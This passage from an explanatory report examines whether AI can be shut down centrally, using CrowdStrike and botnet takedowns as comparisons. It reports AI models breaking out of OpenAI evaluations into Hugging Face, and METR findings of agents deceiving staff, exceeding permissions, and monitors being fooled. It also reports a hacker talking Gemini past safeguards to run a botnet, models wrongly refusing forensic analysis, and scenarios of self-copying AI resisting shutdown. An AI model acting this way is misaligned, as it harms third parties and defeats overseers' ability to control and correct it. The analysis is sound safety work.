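CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over settings files. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*, customers can now receive the files as early as possible, wait for the general release, or postpone or refuse them. Meyers warned that customers who wait will have older information about threats.

Delaying updates makes a sudden stop easier to refuse. A hospital that installs updates a day late would have a day to hear about a faulty one, but it could also use that day to hear about a stop order and block it. Organizations that depend most on a piece of software have the strongest reason to delay its updates, so they might also be the last to stop using it in an emergency.

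CrowdStrike put the new options in its own cloud service, so customers apparently rely on the company to respect their choices. The options protect well against another careless release, but would probably do less against hackers who had taken over CrowdStrike's systems, the danger that worried some members of Congress. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, asked people to imagine what a skilled foreign government could do if a routine update could cause this much disruption.

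### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft set out to reduce the damage a bad update could do. *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes its September 2024 meeting with security companies about letting their products do more of their work outside the kernel. Two months later, Microsoft announced a broader program, the Windows Resiliency Initiative. It now requires companies in its security software partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results, so staged rollout is a condition of that program as well as CrowdStrike's own policy.

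A small group of security companies received an early version of the new system in 2025. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced in *What's next* that the system was generally available on Windows 11. Windows now monitors files, running programs and certain system settings, and passes the information to security products outside the kernel. Those products can still block anything they identify as malicious. If a product or its rules cause problems during startup, Windows has ways to restore the system.

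Under this arrangement, a mistake like the one in July 2024 might crash Falcon without crashing Windows. The computer would lose some of its protection, but its owner could keep working and the machine could still download a fix. CrowdStrike could still stop its own product on every machine at once, but it would be much less likely to stop everything else running on them.

Security companies have reasons to be slow in moving their products out of the kernel. Outside it, the products respond more slowly and have no more power than the malware they are meant to stop, so malware may be able to shut them down more easily. Yosifovich told CIO Dive that running entirely outside the kernel was "almost impossible" without major changes to the products or a loss of power. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some functions to move out and others to stay in the kernel.

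Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, reports that eight companies, including Microsoft, are moving their security products partly out of the kernel. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their versions by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said the new system would "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already had. Falcon will therefore keep some of its code in the kernel, where a fault could still crash the whole computer.

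Microsoft has also worked on making recovery faster. When a Windows 11 computer can't start properly, a feature called Quick Machine Recovery lets it connect to Microsoft, download a repair and install it. In 2024, this might have spared IT staff much of the work of deleting the faulty file by hand. But the feature is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows, which businesses use. An organization that turns it on can recover faster from another supplier's mistake, but it also gives Microsoft a way to change its computers even when they can't start.

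## Which AI systems can be stopped or changed from one point

The argument that AI can be halted centrally assumes that most use of AI passes through the servers of a few companies, and that each company can stop or replace its model for everyone at once. If both assumptions are true, ordering those companies to stop would halt most use of AI. Such an order would work much like the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers in July 2024, except that the shutdown would be deliberate.

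The argument is strongest for models that people can use only through their makers' servers. It is weaker for programs that can switch from one model to another, and it fails for models that people have downloaded.

### How much AI use passes through a few companies

Much of the public data on AI use comes from routers, services that let developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Routers measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

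By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, one of these services, according to *State of AI* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that the share from the four leading US laboratories' closed models, whose weights are private, fell from 64% to 23% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Weekly use of these closed models still grew from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Stopping them would therefore halt far more work than before, but a much smaller share of the total.

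Open-weight models' share of use varies between routers. On the one run by the web-hosting company Vercel, they handled 29% of tokens in June 2026, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 61% of spending. If businesses spend most on the models they depend on most, their dependence is more concentrated than the token counts suggest.

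Router figures leave out ChatGPT use on OpenAI's own website. They probably overstate the share of open-weight models, because people often use a router to choose among models. But they also leave out models that customers run on their own hardware. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that a growing share of AI use is moving to customers' hardware, where cloud companies can't see it.

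Computing power gives another rough measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These figures include research and training as well as answering users, so they don't directly show how much use a stop would affect. But they suggest that a few AI developers control less of the hardware than the argument assumes.

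An open-weight model accessed through a routing service still runs on a company's server. That company can stop it, but may not be the one that made the model. Stopping AI systems centrally would therefore require many hosting companies to cooperate, as well as the well-known AI developers.

### Hosted models

The maker of a closed hosted model is very well placed to stop it, because every authorized copy runs on servers that the maker or a cloud partner controls. If they withdraw the model, users' requests fail unless the company sends them to an older model. Withdrawal only contains the model, because the weights stay in storage, but the company can also restrict access to them or delete them. Users lose whatever they relied on the model for. Restoring a withdrawn model should usually be quick, since the company's own engineers can reach the servers.

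Deciding to stop an AI system can be harder than stopping it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were running on OpenAI's equipment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models got into Hugging Face's servers about two weeks later, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19, roughly a week after that.

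OpenAI has since changed its procedure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

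The new rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the work to continue. This should help when staff are unsure what an alert means, but it would help less if they wrongly concluded that the activity was harmless, as they may have done on June 27.

The deadline also depends on something raising the alarm. OpenAI had not been running its best monitors on the July evaluations, and says its current ones would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitors can also miss attacks. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic described running its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and reliably caught only eight.

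OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would save up to an hour, but a false alarm could then stop a system just as quickly. An AI might also interfere with the shutdown. During the July incident, the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not report that the models used this access to resist being stopped, but a shutdown system would be safer on equipment they can't reach.

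OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will halt some of their own research. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. On September 1, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also pausing some training and evaluations. These pauses are costly, but OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout, so they are weak evidence that a company would withdraw a model used by millions of people.

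### Agent programs that call a hosted model

OpenClaw, an agent program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, became very popular in early 2026. It runs on the owner's computer or a rented server. *Agents Unleashed* explains that each agent keeps its rules and memories in text files, which both the agent and its owner can edit. The program decides what to do by calling a language model, which may be on a server thousands of miles away.

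If the company that runs the model refuses an agent's requests, the agent stops working but stays installed. The company has no way to delete it or give it orders. The owner can restart it, with its memories intact, by connecting it to another model. In the meantime, someone who had let the agent manage their calendar would have to manage it themselves.

*The AI Kill Switch is Dead* gives no figures for how many agents depended on Claude or GPT-5, and there seems to be no published count by provider. The total number of agents is also uncertain. The post cites estimates of 770,000 to 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites about 500,000 installations visible from the internet in late March.

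OpenClaw's default models were Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It could also use models from many other companies. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, says that only the most sophisticated models could then run an agent for long periods. Many early owners probably chose a leading closed model for this reason, so a few companies could have disrupted many of the more capable agents, although OpenClaw did not strictly need those companies' models.

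*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most commercial agents also relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The main exceptions were Chinese products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes this dependence as a potential choke point. But nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers, so blocking one model might not stop them.

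On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use flat monthly plans to run Claude in OpenClaw. Some faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* explains that customers could still buy extra usage or pay per request. The change raised prices for heavy users but didn't fully block access, so it doesn't show how many agents a real cutoff would have stopped.

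It does show how easily owners could get around one. A week before the change took effect, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to move an agent to an open-weight model. An owner could edit a setting to use a model on a hosting company's servers, or run a smaller one on a home computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The guide also suggested asking an AI agent to make the switch.

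By early December 2026, OpenClaw's users had tried 504 models through OpenRouter alone. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, a page of usage figures, lists the ten models they used most that month. Models from three Chinese companies, StepFun, DeepSeek and MiniMax, handled about 86% of the tokens those ten models processed. The only OpenAI model ranked tenth with 1.5%, and the list included no Claude or Gemini models.

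These figures exclude owners who connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, so they don't describe OpenClaw as a whole. Within this traffic, though, an order that stopped only the leading US companies' closed models would have had little effect. OpenRouter could refuse OpenClaw's requests, but owners could then connect directly to the companies that host the models.

Blocking only the dangerous agents would be harder still, because a provider would have to distinguish their requests from those of ordinary customers. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that agents could disguise their requests. The essay suggests also involving the companies that rent out servers and handle payments, since an agent needs a computer to run on and a way to pay for it.

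### Cutting off an agent's credentials

A business that runs its own agents can stop one without shutting off the model for everyone else. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. It works at a model proxy, a server that passes requests from the business's agents to a language model. Each request carries a signed credential that identifies the agent.

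MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how software on the proxy looks for suspicious behavior, such as a leak of personal data, and flags the agent responsible. An administrator reviews the evidence and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The proxy refuses any request that carries a quarantined agent's identity until the administrator restores access.

According to MuleSoft's launch announcement, an operator can stop a single request, a conversation, an agent or every agent a customer has. The company argues that people will act sooner if they can easily undo a mistake. This is sensible, since someone who thinks that acting on a false alarm will lead to a weekend of repairs has a good reason to wait.

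The block doesn't require the agent to cooperate, which makes it more dependable than an instruction to stop. But the product's documentation doesn't fully support the announcement's claim that the block closes every path. A business must register each agent it wants to monitor and set up the block on every proxy it wants to protect. An agent that found another route to a model, perhaps with a stolen password, could keep working. A person must also decide whether to block an agent, as with a similar product from the security company Okta. Okta says that to stop an agent from getting new credentials, administrators must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorizes it.

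*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it covered. Four others could act on their own but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all the agents or withdraw them from use.

### Models on devices that accept updates

Some AI models come with the manufacturer's software and run on the phone, laptop or car itself. A phone maker might install a small model that summarizes messages without an internet connection. To stop the model later, the company could send an update that deletes the weights or turns off the feature.

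The update would reach only phones that were online and accepted it. Owners can take a long time to install updates, as many did with Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited. CrowdStrike's file spread much faster because customers could not refuse it. A manufacturer that wanted to stop a model within hours would need an update channel that owners could not easily switch off, and some owners would object.

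Devices usually accept only updates that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could send the order to turn off a model. The damage would depend on what else used the model. A phone that lost its message summaries would still work and could receive a correction, unlike the computers that crashed in July 2024. Turning off a model that helps steer a car would be much more dangerous.

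### Downloaded models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a computer that never connects to the internet. The model's maker may not know who has a copy, and it has no way to send a command that would work on all the copies, so it cannot delete or contain them. Police could seize individual computers, but they would have to find them first, and the owners would also lose the use of those computers for everything else.

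Deleting the model file from the developer's website does not delete existing copies, and anyone who can edit a copy can remove a built-in stop command.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports the criticism that open-weight models may have flaws nobody can repair centrally. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its hosted model can fix it on its own servers. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone who has the old one switch.

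Copies of open-weight models can sometimes be stopped, however. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can stop the copies on their own servers. But because the weights are public, a customer who loses access can run the same model on another host, perhaps in another country, so a successful stop would need nearly all hosts to cooperate. The Conficker Working Group similarly had to persuade more than 100 registries, but those registries were blocking addresses that almost nobody wanted, while hosting companies would be turning away paying customers.

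### Users who want to keep the software

The comparison with botnets is weakest on whether people want to keep the software. Emotet was useless to the people whose computers it infected, and few would have minded losing it. AI users have chosen their software and often pay for it, so if it stops working, many will look for a way to get it back.

Some users want open weights because no vendor can withdraw them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that national security agencies need models under their own control, partly because relying on a vendor could interrupt an operation. Hugging Face had a similar problem while investigating the July break-in. Bloch writes in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that commercial AI models refused to analyze the attackers' actions because their safeguards misclassified the questions as requests for hacking help. The company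 switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. It would now have a good reason to keep a copy, even if someone ordered all such models to stop.

The number of computers infected with Conficker fell each year as people cleaned or replaced their machines. If a stop order missed some copies of a useful AI model, however, the number of copies might grow as people who had lost the hosted version downloaded their own.

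AI users are in some ways easier to deal with than botnet operators, because most are ordinary people and businesses that don't hide their identities, and many would obey a court order. Some would gladly delete a model that had leaked their passwords, but they might be less willing if it were harming only strangers, just as the owner of an infected camera may not bother to fix it while it still works.

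### A worked example

In this invented example, a million copies of one AI model are running. Hosting companies run 90% of them, 8% are on devices that accept a manufacturer's updates, and users have downloaded the remaining 2%. A stop order reaches every hosted copy and 95% of the devices.

| Where the copies run | Before the order | Stopped | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies' servers | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
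| Updatable devices | 80,000 | 76,000 | 4,000 |
| Users' own hardware | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 976,000 | 24,000 |

The order stops 97.6% of the copies. Downloaded copies were only 2% of the original total, but they are 83% of those still running. Even if every device accepted the update, the 20,000 downloaded copies would keep running. If only 70% of devices accepted it, 44,000 copies would remain.

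How users respond could matter more. Suppose the customers who had been using 5% of the hosted copies download the model and run the same number themselves. That adds 45,000 copies and brings the total to 69,000, almost three times as many as the order missed. Users can legally download the model only if it is open-weight, in which case nothing technical prevents them from running it if they can get the file and suitable hardware. With a closed model, users could not download copies unless someone had leaked or stolen the weights.

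Counting copies is a crude way to judge the result, because a hosted copy may answer many people at once while a downloaded one may sit unused on a hobbyist's desktop. Stopping 97.6% of the copies would probably prevent most of the harm from a model that was giving bad medical advice, but it would not stop a criminal gang from using one of the remaining copies to break into hospitals.

OpenClaw agents don't appear separately in the table because they call a model that runs elsewhere. An agent that used a hosted copy would stop when that copy did, but its owner could switch it to a different model within minutes. The table would then show a successful stop even though the agent was running again.

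### Chips that need a renewed license

A downloaded model can run without contacting its maker, but it still needs a chip. Some proposals would therefore build an update channel into the chip. One is the Center for a New American Security's plan for what Axios calls an "operating license." The issuer could stop a model by refusing to renew the licenses of the chips running it.

Shorter licenses would allow a faster stop, but they would also make a failure of the licensing service more dangerous. The table shows what would happen if that service were down for 78 minutes, the length of time CrowdStrike's faulty file was available. It assumes that each chip renews its license only when the old one expires, and that expiry times are spread evenly.

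| How long a license lasts | Longest wait after a stop order | Chips stopped by a 78-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 5% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.2% |

The licensing service would be a new single point of failure. With one-minute licenses, even a brief outage could interrupt AI services at hospitals and banks around the world, though recovery might be fairly quick if the chips started again as soon as the licensing service returned. Chips could keep running through short outages by renewing well before their licenses expired. But most of them would then have nearly a full license period left when a stop order came, so a typical chip would take longer to stop.

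People would also try to get around the restriction. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need to be much harder to bypass. Someone who owns a chip can spend months looking for a weakness in it. Others could use older chips without the mechanism, or avoid data-center chips. The smaller model in Hugging Face's OpenClaw guide runs on a home computer, so a restriction limited to data centers would not affect it.

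Chip licenses are also an imprecise way to stop a particular model. The authority would have to know which chips were running the model, and might halt other work on the same chips. If it didn't know, it could either leave the model running or shut down many chips that weren't running it.

The power to refuse a license could easily be abused. A government might use it against a foreign competitor or a newspaper it disliked, and an intruder could use it to demand a ransom from everyone who depended on the chips. Countries that feared this would have a reason to make their own chips without the mechanism, and the scheme would then not cover some of the most capable hardware.

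The licensing service would be hard to protect because it would have to sign renewals constantly. If it renewed millions of licenses every minute, it would need working keys on its servers at all times, as Emotet's operators did before the police took over their servers.

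## Whether a self-copying AI would be harder to stop than a botnet

Hosting companies, device makers and issuers of chip licenses can stop an AI only on hardware they control or supply. A self-copying AI, one that places and runs copies of itself on machines without authorization, might end up on other hardware. Pessimists argue that nobody could then stop it, because its copies could run on many machines and no outsider could command them. They also argue that the AI would adapt faster than the people fighting it, and that any copy those people missed could restart the rest.

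The histories of Conficker and Emotet partly support these claims, but a large AI model needs much more of a computer's resources than a bot does, which makes it harder to hide and slower to spread. The evidence about self-copying AI is also mostly indirect. It comes from tests inside AI companies, criminals' use of AI as a tool, and researchers' hypothetical scenarios.

### What a copy needs to run

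A bot can run on a household camera, but the weights of the most advanced AI models often take up terabytes, and a computer must hold them in fast memory to run the model at a reasonable speed. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. One copy of a model with 5 terabytes of weights would need at least eight of these servers, or 64 chips.

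Moving the weights also takes time. The table compares a bot with two AI models of invented sizes, based only on file size and connection speed.

| Software | Size | Sending time at 20 megabits a second (home connection) | Sending time at 1 gigabyte a second (data center) | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1 megabyte | 0.4 seconds | 0.001 seconds | A household camera |
| Small AI model | 20 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 20 seconds | A home computer with 32 gigabytes of memory |
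| Large AI model | 5 terabytes | 23 days | 83 minutes | Eight servers with eight chips each |

In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable computer on the internet in under 10 minutes, according to MalwareTech. The large model in the table would need more than an hour to reach one new site, even over a fast connection. A data center can also limit outgoing data. At 50 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 100 days, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

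A botnet's operators use their victims' computers and electricity for free. An AI that needed 64 advanced chips for each copy would have to buy, rent or steal them. The chips are scarce, and purchases leave records. The owner of an infected camera may never notice, but a company that rents out expensive chips would probably notice if 64 of them were in use and nobody was paying.

The usual reply is that smaller models need much less. The small model in the table could run on many home computers, and anyone can download open-weight models of about that size. But the small model would probably be less capable than the large one, so an AI might have to choose between copies that are easy to place and copies that are good at surviving. An agent like OpenClaw, which calls a hosted model, could copy itself almost as easily as ordinary malware, but the company hosting the model could cut off every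 copy.

Some researchers also point out that many of the world's AI chips are untracked and that some companies rent them out with few identity checks. They think even a concerted international effort might not eliminate every rogue AI of roughly human ability. But they don't claim that such AIs could obtain even 5% of the world's chips, or compete with large companies that own far more. Their critics reply that an AI doing more work would be easier to detect. The two views are fairly close, because a few hidden copies could survive for years without becoming a large operation. The harm they could do depends on their abilities, and a few very capable copies might be more dangerous than a large botnet.

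### Starting copies inside an AI company

An AI that could misuse its developer's chips would not need to find its own. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI models, studied this risk and summarized the study in its *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

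METR examined rogue deployments, its term for groups of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything extreme to gain long-term power.

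METR also tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and a company can read that reasoning just as it could have read the notes. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This protection would weaken if future models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

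The finding may not hold for long, because METR studied the models of early 2026 and companies have since built more capable ones. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months." OpenAI was still able to stop the models that broke into Hugging Face in July once its staff decided to act. This fits METR's conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because there is no sign that the models resisted.

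The study also does not address much of the pessimists' argument. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI that copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet, citing a 2024 METR analysis for this scenario. The 2026 finding concerns a company that controls the servers, knows where they are and can search them, whereas police looking for copies on strangers' machines would have none of these advantages.

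### Stopping copies that take no orders

The Conficker Working Group contained most of the botnet without being able to command the bots, because the bots needed instructions from outside. A copy of an AI might decide for itself what to do next. Cutting it off from the other copies would stop them from coordinating and might stop it from spreading, but it could keep working. In this respect, a self-copying AI would be harder to contain than Conficker.

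Gruetzemacher's containment plan targets five things an AI would need to operate around the world: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. It does not require the copies to obey anyone. A hosting company can switch off a server regardless of what is running on it. This also works on an ordinary botnet's command servers, but it would be far more effective against a large AI model, because the model itself would be on the server.

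This works only on equipment that the authorities can find and control. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices or other systems that they could not easily target. Large models are less likely to spread this way than small ones because they need more hardware. He concedes that a model spread across many consumer devices might need excessive computation and respond very slowly.

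An AI acting alone would have no human operators for police to arrest or monitor. But operators can help or harm a botnet. Conficker's author kept the signing key safe, while Emotet's operators moved servers within reach of the Dutch police. An AI could make mistakes like Emotet's operators did, and METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth suggests that the models of early 2026 would have made many.

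Outsiders can sometimes take control of self-copying software even when it has no operator. Sekoia could have sent commands to every copy of PlugX that contacted its server, because all the copies had the same weakness. Copies of an AI might also share a weakness, especially if they all ran the same weights, since an input that confused one might confuse the others. Researchers have suggested exploiting such weaknesses against hostile agents, but they describe most countermeasures of this kind as theoretical or untested.

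### Whether an AI would adapt faster than defenders

Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's kill-switch address, thinks people exaggerate how much AI has changed cyberattacks. Writing as MalwareTech in September 2026, he argues that fast, self-spreading attacks are decades old. Language models are slow compared with ordinary programs. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello."

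People still carry out some parts of an attack by hand. After breaking into one computer, a ransomware gang usually has to find passwords that let it move to others. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's figures for this step, which took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The average was already falling before ChatGPT came out, so he sees little evidence that AI caused the trend. Many companies take days to respond to an intrusion, so they already lose to human attackers.

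Hutchins also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to take over a simulated company network. The network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended, but the model took it over completely in only three of ten attempts. He estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. This evidence is dated, because Anthropic has since released stronger models. The model's results in the test were also still improving when it reached its spending limit.

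Hutchins argues more convincingly that some defenses work no matter how quickly an attacker moves. If a company stores its passwords where an intruder can't read them, the intruder can't steal them by moving faster. Most office computers don't need to connect directly to one another, so a company can block those connections to make it harder for an attack to spread. Security software can also disconnect a computer automatically when it detects an obvious attempt to steal passwords, and none of these defenses requires AI.

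SQL Slammer and WannaCry spread quickly, but neither could rewrite itself when defenders found a way to stop it. Conficker changed only when its author wrote a new version. An AI that could study a failed attack and try something different would have both a worm's reach and its author's judgment. Hutchins's historical examples don't show how defenders would cope with that. He is also writing mainly about criminals, who he says have mostly not adopted AI agents. If they did on a large scale, he thinks "all bets are going to be off" for defenses that rely on AI to react to attacks.

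The defenses he recommends would still help, because an AI cannot steal a password it has no way of reading. But many organizations don't use them, just as many were slow to install the patch against Conficker. According to figures from 2024, organizations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly published flaw. Hospitals and small utilities often struggle most to keep up, since they cannot easily shut down their systems to install updates. A self-copying AI could run on the machines of organizations like these even if the best-defended companies kept it out.

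### A botnet that a criminal ran with AI

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a criminal using AI to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, obtained more than 200 records of sessions between a Russian-speaking hacker and Google's Gemini, covering about a month in March and April 2026. The hacker gave instructions, writing 11% of the text in the sessions, and Gemini wrote the programs, operated the botnet and diagnosed most of the problems.

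On March 23, he told the AI to move the botnet to a new command server, using a guide that the AI had helped prepare. The AI started at 12:42 p.m. and had the new server running six minutes later, after fixing two faults.

The six-minute figure excludes much of the work. When the hacker returned from a break at 2:20 p.m., the AI reported that no bots had connected. At 3:12 p.m., the AI worked out that the old and new servers were both receiving traffic and told him to shut down the old one. He did this at 3:22 p.m., and the bots reconnected. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, including his break, and still required him to step in.

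The recovery was quick, even though the person behind it seems to have done almost none of the technical work. TrickBot took about four weeks to recover in 2020, though it was far larger. TrendAI notes that the operation's instructions all fit in three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes, which other criminals could copy and use. It concludes that takedowns still work, but have less effect if criminals can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

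A new server helps a botnet only if the bots will connect to it. In the dental clinic's case, the bots apparently found the new server at an address they already used. A replacement server would not have restored Emotet, because police had changed the bots' server lists. AI could therefore do much more to undo a takedown that only shuts down servers than one that also changes the bots. TrendAI advises combining server seizures with network blocks and continuing to watch for bots that try to reconnect.

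The case is weaker evidence about an AI that acts for itself. The hacker chose the goals, and he depended on a hosted model that Google could have stopped him from using. Although he had persuaded the AI to ignore many of its safeguards, it refused to build a program that would spread through a network by itself, and he moved on to other tasks. A different model might not have refused. In another session, the AI failed to finish a break-in because it lost track of what it was doing, which would be a serious fault in an agent trying to keep itself running for months without help.

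### Whether one surviving copy could restart the rest

A shutdown that misses a few copies may only delay an AI that can spread again. Suppose a fraction *f* of the copies survive and their number then doubles every *T* days. They return to their original number after

*T* × log₂(1/*f*) days

The table gives the delay for two doubling times.

| Share of copies that survive | Doublings needed | Delay if copies double daily | Delay if copies double every 30 days |
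|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3 days | 100 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7 days | 199 days |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 days | 299 days |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 20 days | 598 days |

If the copies double every day, stopping 99.9% of them instead of 90% delays their regrowth by only about another week. Lengthening the doubling time from one day to 30 makes every delay 30 times as long. Defenders might therefore gain more from making new hardware hard to get than from hunting down the last few copies, at least in the first weeks.

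The formula assumes that the survivors keep multiplying and that nobody removes any of them, and neither is certain. Version C of Conficker did not spread to new victims, and its numbers fell after the updates stopped. An AI's copies would dwindle too if defenders found them faster than the AI could make new ones. After a major incident, hosting companies would presumably check much more carefully who was using their chips. One surviving copy could restart the rest if it found suitable machines and avoided discovery for long enough, but the pessimistic argument doesn't show that either would be easy.

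Because of the same risk, Gruetzemacher wants officials to eliminate an AI, not just contain it, before they lift any restrictions. He calls this step threat neutralization. Conficker's defenders never fully eliminated the worm, so they had no clear point at which to stop blocking it.

How hard an AI is to stop depends partly on whether it resists. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact in unintended ways, from cases in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Engineers might only have to disable whatever linked the systems before turning them back on. Against an AI that resists, officials would impose restrictions step by step and keep each one until they had verified that the threat was gone.

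Such an AI might deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a limited "safe mode" so that engineers can check them before restoring full service. He thinks the only dependable solution is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had already threatened humanity's survival, because after months of quiet they would face great pressure to reconnect everything.

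### Acting before an AI has spread

Gruetzemacher also classifies hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves. The table paraphrases his four cases.

| | Not yet widespread or deeply established | Widespread or deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that may resist shutdown but is not a serious problem to contain | A swarm of simple agents, each of them weak, that is hard to eradicate because there are so many |
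| **More capable** | A recently escaped AI that still depends on computers people can identify | An AI that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical equipment |

Botnets are most like a swarm of AI copies, since defenders could limit what the Conficker botnet did but never got rid of it. A capable AI that had only just escaped might be much more dangerous than Conficker, but it could have so few copies that switching off one data center would stop it. Gruetzemacher expects this early period to be short. He also doubts that an incident would ever call for closing just two or three data centers, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably have spread to many.

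Researchers who study AI agents for cyberattacks reach a similar view by considering what an agent would need to keep running. Early agents might not earn enough to pay for their computing power, so they could fail before doing much damage. Agents that could support themselves might become something like a botnet that runs on AI chips, and would be extremely hard to find and remove. Disruption is therefore most likely to work before an agent has spread. The researchers suggest cutting off its money and computing power and disrupting its network connections, among other measures, but they do not expect any single measure to work reliably.

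Acting early requires someone to notice the problem and have the authority to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' safety policies set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It describes firewalls and malware detection as essential but says they may not be enough, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The July incident illustrates how hard it is to act early, since OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

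This advice conflicts with the lesson from CrowdStrike's failure, which was to be cautious. A company that waits to confirm an alarm may miss the period when shutting down one data center would be enough, but a company that acts on every alarm will sometimes shut down a harmless system. A mistaken shutdown does fairly little harm if the system is an internal test that staff can restart the next day. It would do much more harm if the system were a hosted model that hospitals were using.

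### Measures for an AI that has already spread

Vermeer examines three options for countering an AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems built to fight the rogue one. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

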